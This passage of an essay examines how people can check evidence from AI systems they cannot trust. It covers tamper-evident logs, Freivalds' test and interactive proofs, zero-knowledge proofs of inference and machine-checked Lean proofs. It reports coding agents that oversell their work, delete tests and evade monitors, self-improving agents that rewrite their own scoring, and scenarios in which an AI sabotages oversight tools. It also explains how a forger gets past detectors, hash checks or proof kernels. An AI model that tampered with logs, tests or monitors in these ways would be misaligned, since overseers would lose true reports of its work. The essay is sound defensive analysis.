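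Even if a detector is kept out of training, a deceptive model can get past it if the developer keeps retraining until a version passes. Suppose a developer retrains a model from scratch whenever a probe raises an alarm, every version is deceptive, and the probe misses 5% of deceptive models. If the misses are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one of the first 14 versions will pass.

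Developers could therefore reserve some detectors for a final check and record how often they use them. This restricts developers, who would normally respond to an alarm by fixing the model and testing it again. Finding and correcting the cause in the training data is probably safer than training the model not to trigger the alarm, but each repeat of the check still gives a bad model another chance to pass. Even a detector that no model has trained against needs the true activations, which are harder to guarantee when AI systems run the computers that record them.

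## Can logs and audits be trusted when AI systems write them?

Test scores, transcripts and activations all reach the overseer as computer files. Before relying on one, she needs to know whether it was accurate when written and whether anyone has changed it since. Hashes can reveal later changes, but not whether the original was accurate.

Suppose a *coding agent*, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision, works overnight on a company's software. It logs each action, and an engineer reads the log in the morning.

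### Keys that no longer exist

The simplest protection is a *hash chain*, in which the hash stored with each entry also covers the previous hash:

Y(j) = H(Y(j−1), D(j))

Here, D(j) is entry number j and H is the hash function. If the agent changes entry 90, Y(90) changes and so does every hash after it. Anyone who kept a copy of Y(100) can detect the change. But if nobody kept a copy, an agent that controls the computer can rewrite entry 90, recalculate the later hashes and leave a chain with no visible flaw.

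Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this for a computer that contacts a trusted machine only now and then. The two start with a shared secret key, A(0). For each entry, the computer uses the current key to calculate a *message authentication code*, a short tag that nobody can produce without that key. It then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one:

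Z(j) = MAC(A(j), Y(j))

A(j+1) = H(A(j))

Suppose the agent takes over the computer just after entry 100. It finds key 101, but nobody knows how to run a hash backwards, so it can't work out the earlier keys, including the one it would need to write a new entry 90. It can delete entries 90 to 100, but the trusted machine, which can calculate every key from A(0), will find the gap. Ending the log at entry 89 doesn't work either, because a finished log needs a closing entry, and the agent doesn't have the key to write one there.

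From entry 101 onwards, the agent can write any entry and give it a valid tag. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can prevent this. Cryptography can't stop anyone from deleting a log either, though it can reveal the deletion later. Preventing deletion takes hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disc or a printer. The more often the owner expects takeovers, the more often the computer should send its entries to the trusted machine.

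Kelsey warned in a 2006 email that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (see Travis H.'s reply, *Interesting bit of a quote*, 2006). That assumption is reasonable for a computer that a hacker breaks into after logging has begun, but poor for a coding agent that has written the log since the first entry, because there may be no period of honest logging to protect.

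### A proof in 640 bytes

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that whoever keeps the log is dishonest from the start. It relies on outside auditors, who don't need to store the log.

The log's keeper hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing the results until a single hash remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree*, and the last hash is its *root*. The keeper signs and publishes a new root whenever it adds an entry.

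Suppose there are eight entries and an auditor wants proof that the third is in the log. The keeper sends the entry along with three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes the third entry and calculates

h(3–4) = H(h(3), h(4))

h(1–4) = H(h(1–2), h(3–4))

root = H(h(1–4), h(5–8))

If the hash computed from an entry and its proof matches the published root, the entry is in the log. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so an entry in a log of a million (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a billion entries, it would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a 3-kilobyte proof, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

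The auditor also needs to know that the keeper didn't rewrite old entries between one root and the next. If the log has grown from four entries to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root and h(5–8), so she needs only h(5–8) to check that the first four entries are unchanged. Proofs for other log sizes take a few more hashes.

A dishonest keeper might still show different logs to different auditors. To prevent this, whoever submits an entry sends the signed root to the auditors, who compare the roots they receive. At least one auditor must be honest, and the auditors must carry out their checks. If the keeper knows that nobody will ever check an entry, it can change that entry without risk.

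Engineers are now including witnesses of this kind in plans for the web. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard from July, covers the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Each issuer would log every certificate it issues, and other parties would add their signatures after verifying that the log operates correctly.

### False from the first line

Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious client could put garbage into the log. If the agent writes "all tests passed" without running any tests, the entry gets a valid proof like any other. Suppose a dishonest agent leaves its misconduct out of the log 95% of the time. An honest agent has none to report, so a log showing no misconduct gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 (1 / 0.95) in favour of honesty, whether or not the log is stored in a Merkle tree.

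The tree does stop the agent from changing the log afterwards. If the engineer finds a deleted test a month later, the agent can't go back and add a report of the deletion to the old log.

Recording an agent's actions where it can't reach the record helps with both problems. The company can route the agent's commands through a separate computer that the agent can't log in to, which records each command and its result. The agent doesn't write this record and can't edit it. The record will show a passing test only if a test passed. The agent might weaken the test to make it pass, but the record will show that change too. Greenblatt (2026) reported in August that investigators had found AI agents trying to tamper with logs, so the precaution is worth the trouble.

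An outside record misses anything the agent does by another route, and a long list of commands can be very hard to interpret. An engineer with only ten minutes will probably read the agent's summary instead.

### How often agents misreport their work

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) estimated how far those summaries can be trusted. The research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff's use of coding agents. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It couldn't convert one, so it deleted that test and reported the tests as converted, with a green tick.

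A language model read each transcript and applied detailed rules. It looked for *overselling*, where the agent makes its work seem more complete or better checked than it is, and for *monitor evasion*, where the agent weakens a review or monitoring process without permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences.

| Source of sessions | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
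|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The headline figure of about 2% therefore applies to the public sessions. Across both sources, the rate is about 1% for each behaviour. The two sources differ so much that a company should measure its own agents rather than rely on either number.

The 1.8% rate of severe overselling may understate the problem, because an agent has little reason to oversell work that went well. Suppose that one session in ten goes wrong in a way the user would want to know about, and that all the severe overselling happens in those sessions. The agent then severely misreports 18% of its failures. This figure is closer to a forging rate, and it still leaves out milder overselling.

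Zhang took particular care to avoid false accusations in severe cases, so the judge probably missed some real severe cases. It could also detect only what the transcripts revealed. Having whole transcripts still made a big difference, because an engineer who read only the report on the converted tests would have had no reason to suspect that a test was missing.

### Agents that edit their own scoring

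Some agents also edit the software that tests them. A *self-improving agent* repeatedly rewrites its own *harness*, the code around the language model that manages its tools, memory and tests. It runs each new version on a set of tasks and keeps the versions that score well. An edit that raises the recorded score without improving the agent therefore has a good chance of being kept, whether or not it was made for that purpose.

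In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) describe a mostly harmless change in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving it. To test how well AI auditors detect such edits, they had a language model write pairs of edits and insert them into real changes. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one was tampering.

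They then had one of the auditors, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, check published runs of five systems. Four were self-improving agents. The fifth, ScientistOne, does research and doesn't rewrite its own harness, but it can change the files and settings it works with.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | A common target | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Running the agent | 42% |
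| HyperAgents | 73.6% | Scoring it | 59% |
| DGM | 63.1% | Recording results | 30% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | Running the agent | 41% |
| AFlow | 18.3% | Scoring it | 38% |

Protecting only the scoring code would therefore miss much of the problem. The final best agents also still had an average of 5.2 findings of tampering in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, some dating from the first ten rounds of runs that lasted 80 to 100 rounds.

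These percentages are rough. In the test with planted edits, Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure is probably lower, because the harmless edits in the test were made to resemble tampering and most real ones aren't. But Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering. Wang and colleagues inspected some of its predictions by hand, but the audit of real runs has no verified labels to check them against.

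In the audit, an edit counts as tampering because of its effect, such as making a stored score differ from the real one, whatever the intention behind it. So the audit isn't evidence that the agents were being deceptive. But a false score misleads anyone who chooses an agent by it, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. The obvious fix is to keep the scoring code, test answers and results on a computer that the agent can't change.

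### A compiler with a hidden passenger

Someone has to write the software on that computer, and sabotage can be very hard to find even when every line of code is open to inspection. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984.

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read. A program called a *compiler* translates it into a *binary*, which the computer runs and which hardly anyone reads. The compiler is also a program with source code of its own, and people normally use an old version of it to compile the new one. Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, used this to hide a back door in three steps:

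1. He changed the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a back door.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it put both changes into the copy.
3. He compiled this version once, then removed both changes from the source code.

Compiling the clean source code with the sabotaged binary produces another sabotaged binary. *Trojan horses* (LeFebvre, 1985) quotes Thompson's account of the login program in an online discussion of the attack. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't entirely create yourself (reprinted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). He added that the same attack would work on other programs that handle programs, and even on the lowest-level instructions inside the hardware, where it would be even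 harder to detect.

The computer scientist David Wheeler later worked out a way to detect such tampering, called *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose an engineer has a compiler's source code and suspects its binary. She compiles the source code with a second, independent compiler. The result should do the same job as the suspect binary, but it won't be identical because the two compilers translate differently. She then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the original binary is clean and was made by compiling that source code with itself, the final result should match it exactly. If the original contains hidden code that isn't in the source, they will differ.

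The second compiler can have faults, and even sabotage of its own, as long as they don't affect the compiler being checked in the same way. The method also requires that the same source code always compiles to the same binary. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source code, so someone still has to read the source code. Even so, Thompson's moral was a little too pessimistic, because a programmer doesn't have to write everything herself if she can find a second compiler that the saboteur didn't tamper with.

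### AI that helps build its own oversight

An AI that writes monitoring software resembles Thompson's compiler because it can influence the tools people will use to check its successors. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises this worry in an appendix on how Google DeepMind's AI could cause severe harm. The reviewers write that "the central risk is circularity" because the company uses AI to build, evaluate and interpret the systems meant to constrain AI.

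In one scenario, a misaligned model leaves small weaknesses in safety tests, monitors or logs while doing routine work on them. Months later, a more capable model passes the weakened tests or does something the logs fail to record. The first model might not need to be very stealthy, since people can't carefully review everything an AI writes at high speed.

A weakness that lowers a monitor's detection rate by only a few percentage points can make the absence of an alarm much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a monitor raises false alarms on 1% of harmless models and misses 1% of dangerous ones. The absence of an alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 99 in favour of safety. If the weakness makes the monitor miss 4% of dangerous models, its detection rate falls only from 99% to 96%, but the ratio drops to about 25.

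The reviewers rate this scenario's plausibility as low to moderate, and rising. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and came up with the scenarios themselves, so their review is not evidence that any such sabotage has happened or of how carefully the company checks AI-written changes.

The reviewers consider a related scenario highly plausible unless oversight is robust, and it doesn't require a misaligned model. As an AI builds up a good record, staff give it more freedom and check it less, until nobody understands the software well enough to notice when something is wrong. A single bad change can be very expensive even without AI. The reviewers cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

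Wheeler's idea applies to some of this. A company could have a separate team, using another developer's model, write a second scoring program and run both programs on the same saved transcripts. Someone should investigate any differences in the scores. This comparison is weaker than Wheeler's because the results from two untampered compilers must match exactly after the second step, whereas two untampered scoring programs may disagree about a borderline case. Two models trained on much the same text may also miss the same problems.

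### Safety research written by AI

AI systems also do a growing share of AI safety research. Many researchers hope that each generation of models will help determine whether the next one can be trusted. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could go badly wrong even if no model is *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

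The research would have to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. Nobody can measure this directly by giving a powerful model the chance to do great harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and probes, and judge how far the results apply to real use. Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic mistakes in such judgements. Training on human approval then favours the mistakes that reviewers miss, as it did with the robot hand.

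There will also be mistakes that no human would think to look for. In one example, an AI researcher saves a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test learns from the file name that it is being tested.

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose an AI writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is safe. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, their conclusions may all be wrong. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and there may be too many papers for people to trace the shared assumptions.

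Human researchers make correlated mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a wrong assessment of an AI system might be discovered only after the system is deployed. Errors can also carry over, because each model helps to assess the next. If every assessment had an independent 5% chance of an undetected mistake, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one mistake across ten assessments. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent, since a model that passed by mistake could make the next assessment worse.

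The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for automating AI safety research in April 2025. He worries that AI will speed up work on more capable models while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few. He thinks there is a real chance of automating safety research without disaster, beginning with research that can be checked by experiments or formal proofs. Much of that research looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Automated researchers could then do a huge amount of work on better ways to check the rest.

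Part of his answer to the problem of human judgement is that people already face it. If human researchers could solve the whole problem alone, they must be able to recognise a solution. But he admits that this is less comforting than it sounds, because a scientist who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, and may not have such evidence about an AI.

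Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith less than their conclusions suggest, because they don't oppose automation and Carlsmith doesn't think checking will be easy. They differ mainly on how much progress the research can make through experiments. Carlsmith's optimism seems justified for a claim such as "this training method reduces cheating on these tests", because another team can repeat the experiment. It seems less justified for the claim that a new model is safe to release, because that requires judging hundreds of such results together.

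Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure how well that judgement works. Researchers could give AI agents projects that people have already finished, but too recently to be in the agents' training data, and compare the agents' conclusions with the people's. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The share of errors the second team missed would estimate the forging rate for research, but only for the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant.

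## Can a claim be checked without trusting whoever made it?

Some claims can be checked without relying on a reviewer's judgement. Suppose an AI claims that 1,022,117 isn't a prime number and gives 1,009 and 1,013 as its factors. Anyone can multiply the two, and if the result is 1,022,117, the claim is true, whatever the AI was trying to do. A prime has no such factors, so however skilled the AI is, a false claim could pass only if the checker made a mistake in the multiplication.

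*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a *certificate* to a proof in a book, which a reader can check without asking the author anything. A certificate is useful if checking it takes much less work than finding it. For many calculations, nobody knows a short certificate, but a verifier who makes random choices can often still check the result with little work.

### Twenty random vectors

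AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and reports the result as C. Doing the multiplication again by the usual textbook method would take about n³ steps. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper test. The verifier makes a vector r, a list of n entries, by tossing a coin for each entry and writing down 0 or 1. She then checks whether

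A(Br) = Cr

This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, at about n² steps each. If C is right, the two sides always agree.

In a small example, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI reports 51 instead of 50.

| Random vector r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
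| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

Half of the vectors expose the error, and at least half expose any wrong product, however the forger arranges its errors. When an entry of C is off by d, switching the coin toss for that entry's column from 0 to 1, with the other tosses fixed, changes the gap between the two sides by d in that entry's row. The gap can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two vectors exposes the error.

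Testing a claimed matrix product with 20 independent random vectors lets a wrong product pass with a probability of at most (1/2)²⁰, or about 1 in a million. A correct product always passes, so a pass is at least about a million times as likely for a correct product as for a wrong one. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, recomputing the product takes a trillion multiplications, while testing it with 20 vectors takes about 6 billion steps, roughly 170 times fewer. Being more capable doesn't improve an AI's chance of getting a wrong product past the test. However, the test needs exact arithmetic, and AI chips round their results. A verifier of real AI computations therefore has to allow small differences, and a forger could hide small errors among them.

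### The answer has to come first

The guarantee fails if the AI learns the vectors before it reports C. If it knows that the verifier will use (1, 1), it can report (44, 49) as the bottom row, which adds up to 93 as the correct row does. Even 20 vectors don't prevent this when a row has more than 20 entries, because some set of errors in that row will always pass all 20 checks. The forging rate then rises from under one in a million to 100%.

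So the verifier must have C, or at least a hash of it, before she tosses her coins. The tosses must also be unpredictable, because an AI that runs her computer, or knows how her program generates its "random" numbers, can work out the vectors in advance. The watermark in the plant's commands had the same weakness, but the coin tosses only have to stay secret until the AI has committed to an answer.

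### Proof by questioning

Freivalds' test needs only one message from the *prover*, the party making the claim. A verifier who can ask follow-up questions can check much more. The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, lets her check a sum with a huge number of terms while calculating only one value of the formula that generates the terms.

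Suppose the formula is g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1, and the prover claims that its values for all four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1 add up to 10. The true total is 1 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 9.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, with x left open. The true answer is 5x + 2, which gives 2 + 7 = 9 for x = 0 and x = 1. The prover needs 10, so it has to send something else, such as 6x + 2.
2. She draws a random number for x, say 4. The prover's formula gives 26, and the truth is 22. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 26.
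3. She asks for g(4, y) with y left open. The true answer is 4y + 9, but the prover sends 8y + 9 to reach 26.
4. She draws 7 for y and calculates g(4, 7) herself. It is 37, the prover's formula gives 65, and she rejects the claim.

A false claim can pass only if a random draw lands where the prover's false formula agrees with the true one. Both formulas are straight lines, and two different lines meet in at most one point. If the verifier draws from a million numbers, each draw gives the prover at most a one in a million chance. With 30 variables instead of two, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the check takes only 30 rounds, and the prover's total chance is at most 30 in a million. Real systems lower this chance by drawing from much larger ranges.

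An *interactive proof* is any exchange of this kind with two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim almost always convinces the verifier. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, no prover can convince her except with some small probability. That probability is an upper limit on the forging rate for every forger, including ones nobody has built yet. Greater ability doesn't help because the prover has to send its formula before the draw, and two different lines meet at most once, however much computing the prover does.

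According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. Debate can settle the same large class of problems, but an interactive proof needs only one prover, with no opponent to point out lies. The method works only for precise mathematical claims. Nobody knows how to turn "this ten-year strategy is sound" into a polynomial, which is why researchers still study debate.

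### Models that prove their answers

If a sound check exists for some kind of question, a developer can train a model to pass it. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and adds that 212 − 159 = 53. A short program can confirm that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

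*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes *self-proving models*, which Amit and colleagues proposed in 2025. A fixed verifier written by people questions the trained model about each answer. Soundness comes from the verifier, so it doesn't depend on how well the training went. A badly trained model will often fail to prove its answers, leaving the user without one she can rely on, but she will hardly ever accept a false one. This is a much better way to fail than a chatbot giving wrong answers that sound like its correct ones.

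Proven soundness also changes what a model can learn in training. Human raters make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit, as the robot hand did, but a verifier with proven soundness leaves almost none to exploit, unless the program that implements it has a bug. The same paper mentions related work on *prover–verifier games* and *neural interactive proofs*, which asks when the stable outcomes of a game between provers and verifiers amount to a valid proof system. If the verifier is itself a trained model, a theorem about lines no longer guarantees its soundness.

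The main limit is that somebody has to write a verifier for each kind of question, and no such verifier is known for most of what people ask an AI.

### When soundness rests on an assumption

Checking a claim through questions and answers is inconvenient if thousands of people want to check it. The *Fiat–Shamir heuristic* removes the need for this exchange by having the prover calculate the random draws from a hash of its own messages. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that the result then depends on some problem being computationally hard.

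For example, suppose the AI runs Freivalds' test by hashing C and using the hash to generate the 20 vectors. It can't choose the vectors freely, but it can privately try wrong matrices until one passes. That takes about a million tries, which is not many for a computer. Using 128 vectors instead would raise the number to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, provided the hash function has no weakness the AI could exploit.

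Computer scientists call a protocol of this sort an *argument*, as distinct from a *proof*. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) defines both, and the only difference is that a proof must be sound against every prover, while an argument need only be sound against provers with realistic computing power. The difference matters a little more than usual for AI oversight, because a very capable AI might find a faster attack on the underlying mathematics. But the same mathematics protects banks and governments, so its failure would create more urgent problems than a broken argument system.

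### Proving which model gave an answer

An overseer who has tested a model may want to know whether the answers she now gets come from that same model. The company that runs it may not want to show her its weights, the numbers set during training. Zero-knowledge proofs can answer her question without revealing the weights. The company first publishes a commitment to the weights, something like a hash. For each answer, it then proves that the committed weights produce that output from the given input.

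*NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation one layer at a time. The prover runs the model, hashes each layer's result, and produces a separate proof that each layer's output follows from its input. Because the proofs don't depend on each other, many machines can work on them at once. For models up to a certain width, each proof is only about 7 kilobytes.

The obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to make such proofs. *DiFR* (2025) called them impractical for everyday use, citing a system called zkLLM that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) would take about 18 days. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes a separate proof for each token, whereas one pass can cover many tokens once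 the text exists.

Reported proving times had improved by October 2026. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a model was trained, reports 15.7 seconds to prove a 512-token pass through a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. For models with one to two billion parameters, proofs took 41 to 59 seconds in total. Sum-checks kept the large matrix products to only 4 to 6 seconds of that, while more than half went on softmax, which turns scores into proportions and is awkward to express in algebra. Two minutes for 512 tokens is tolerable for an occasional audit but not for every message a chatbot sends, and the leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

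*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method. The company commits to every intermediate value with a Merkle tree, which took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, and later reveals the values along a path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the same model's computation and 2.36 seconds to check it. The newer method is faster because it leaves most of the computation unchecked, so it is closer to a spot check than to a full proof.

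All of these methods show that a particular model produced a particular output. They would expose a company that secretly swapped in another model. They give no evidence that the output is true or that the model is aligned.

### Forty-three million lines that nobody has to read

Checking claims without trust has come furthest in mathematics. In a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) explains that a computer checks a *formal proof* exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres. Lean is currently the most prominent software for checking such proofs. A part of it called the *kernel* checks every step, regardless of whether a professor or an AI wrote it.

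In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians took months to check it and found a serious gap. Humans occasionally advised the agents on priorities, but Anthropic's timeline of the project, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that people wrote no mathematics or Lean code beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

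In October, Axiom Math published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Around a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), AI agents directed by its staff wrote the new version's 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Reading one line every second, day and night, would take a person 500 days. The work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, as well as many typos and other minor errors. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues mention a problem in a published argument for one important step, which they had to prove another way. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports that about a week later the company released a formal version of the Stacks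 Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, some with Lean code that lets a computer check the proof. About 45% had such code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

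A machine-checked proof is about as good as evidence from an untrusted AI gets. An overseer could suspect all the agents that wrote the proofs of wanting to deceive her and still accept the theorems. But she has to know what each theorem states, whether the checker works, and what the proof assumes.

### The right proof of the wrong statement

Buzzard gives a plausible-looking two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. It is more dangerous for a theorem to accidentally assume something impossible, because the theorem is then trivially true and a formal proof of it will pass.

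For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program called Comparator confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, a library of definitions and proofs that human experts have checked carefully. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the *sporadic groups*, the 26 that fit into no family. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that these definitions are correct is that the code proves the theorem.

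This is better evidence than it sounds. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would probably be false and therefore unprovable. But a definition that let in too many groups would only make it easier to prove that every finite simple group is on the list. Somebody should still read the 5,600 lines, which is possible, unlike reading 43 million.

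Sometimes the code proves less than the paper. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the code proves one of the corollaries. A reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would easily assume that the code proves the main result. The website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of its own Lean files. *The Footprint Moved* reports that all 26 passed six different kernels, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

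In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different objection, that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the written proof may still be wrong. They argue that the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, differ in this way. This is a problem for an overseer who relies on the written proof to understand why the theorem holds, but not for one who only needs to know whether it holds.

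Speed makes all of this worse, because a mistaken definition in a shared library affects every theorem that uses it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal in their title, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but think rushing it would more likely do lasting damage than good.

### A disproof that fooled two checkers

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The proof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of Nanoda, an independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and the proof used both. Nanoda's developer had fixed its bug a week before Lean's became known. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence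 but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of Nanoda's bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel and advised anyone who might face malicious proofs to update Nanoda as well (Lean, 2026).

Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival system, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker has caught a false proof that got past a kernel. De Moura replies that two checkers still help, since the false proof needed two separate bugs. Both points seem fair. If two checkers each wrongly accept one random false proof in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in 100 million. But this calculation assumes random proofs, whereas a forger looks for one that gets past both checkers, and AI agents are very good at finding software flaws.

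Lean's developers responded with more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four that now come with the software. Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by the developer Joachim Breitner. The official kernel checked that proof, which makes the arrangement slightly circular, as in Alston's goldfinch example. Another checker, con-ron, is a version of con-leche in a different programming language, which protects against faults in the software used to build it, much as Wheeler's second compiler does. A user can recheck a proof with all of them, but the standard recheck runs only the official kernel, so a forger has to get past the others only if someone chooses to run them.

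*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a bet that within a year an AI-written proof of a significant result will pass Comparator, get the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and still take 48 hours or more to expose as flawed. Even if that happens, two days is a short time for an error to last compared with the roughly two months it took to find the gap in Wiles's first proof.

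### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about the physical world has to start from assumptions that a proof checker can't verify, such as that a sensor is working. Someone could prove that a controller opens a valve whenever the pressure reading goes above a limit. At Natanz the readings were false, so that theorem would have stayed true even as the centrifuges broke.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose using proofs for AI safety. They argue that AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical technology, and that above some level of capability or risk, the developer should have to show that a system is safe. In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that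 the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as less than a one in a million chance of harm.

Critics object that nobody can prove a world model correct. Mathematics can show what follows from a description of people, weather or cells, but whether the description is accurate is an empirical question. The chance of harm is then only known to be below

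P(harm according to the model) + P(the model is wrong in a way that matters)

If the first is one in a million and the second is 2%, the total could be as high as about 2%, with almost none of it coming from the proof.

Supporters' first reply is that a model doesn't have to be exact. Engineers can't prove how strong a particular steel beam is, so they assume a low value and build in a margin. Likewise, a proof that a robot arm always stops in time could cover every plausible amount of friction instead of one measured value. This works well for quantities people know how to bound, but badly for effects nobody thought to include.

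They also point out that people can inspect an explicit model. Experts can argue about its written list of assumptions, whereas a neural network tested only on examples comes with no such list. This is an advantage, but a smaller one if the model is so large that an AI has to write it. People would then face the problem of the 5,600 lines again, without a theorem about groups to reveal their mistakes.

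A third reply is to keep monitoring the system once it is in use. If events depart from what the world model predicts, a simpler and safer controller takes over. This works only if the AI can't forge the sensor readings and the first event the model fails to predict isn't a disaster.

The objection is also stronger when the system under control is a capable planner. A model that is right about 98% of ordinary plans may be wrong about far more than 2% of the plans an AI picks, for the same reason that a planner's search tends to find plans that fool the vault's cameras.

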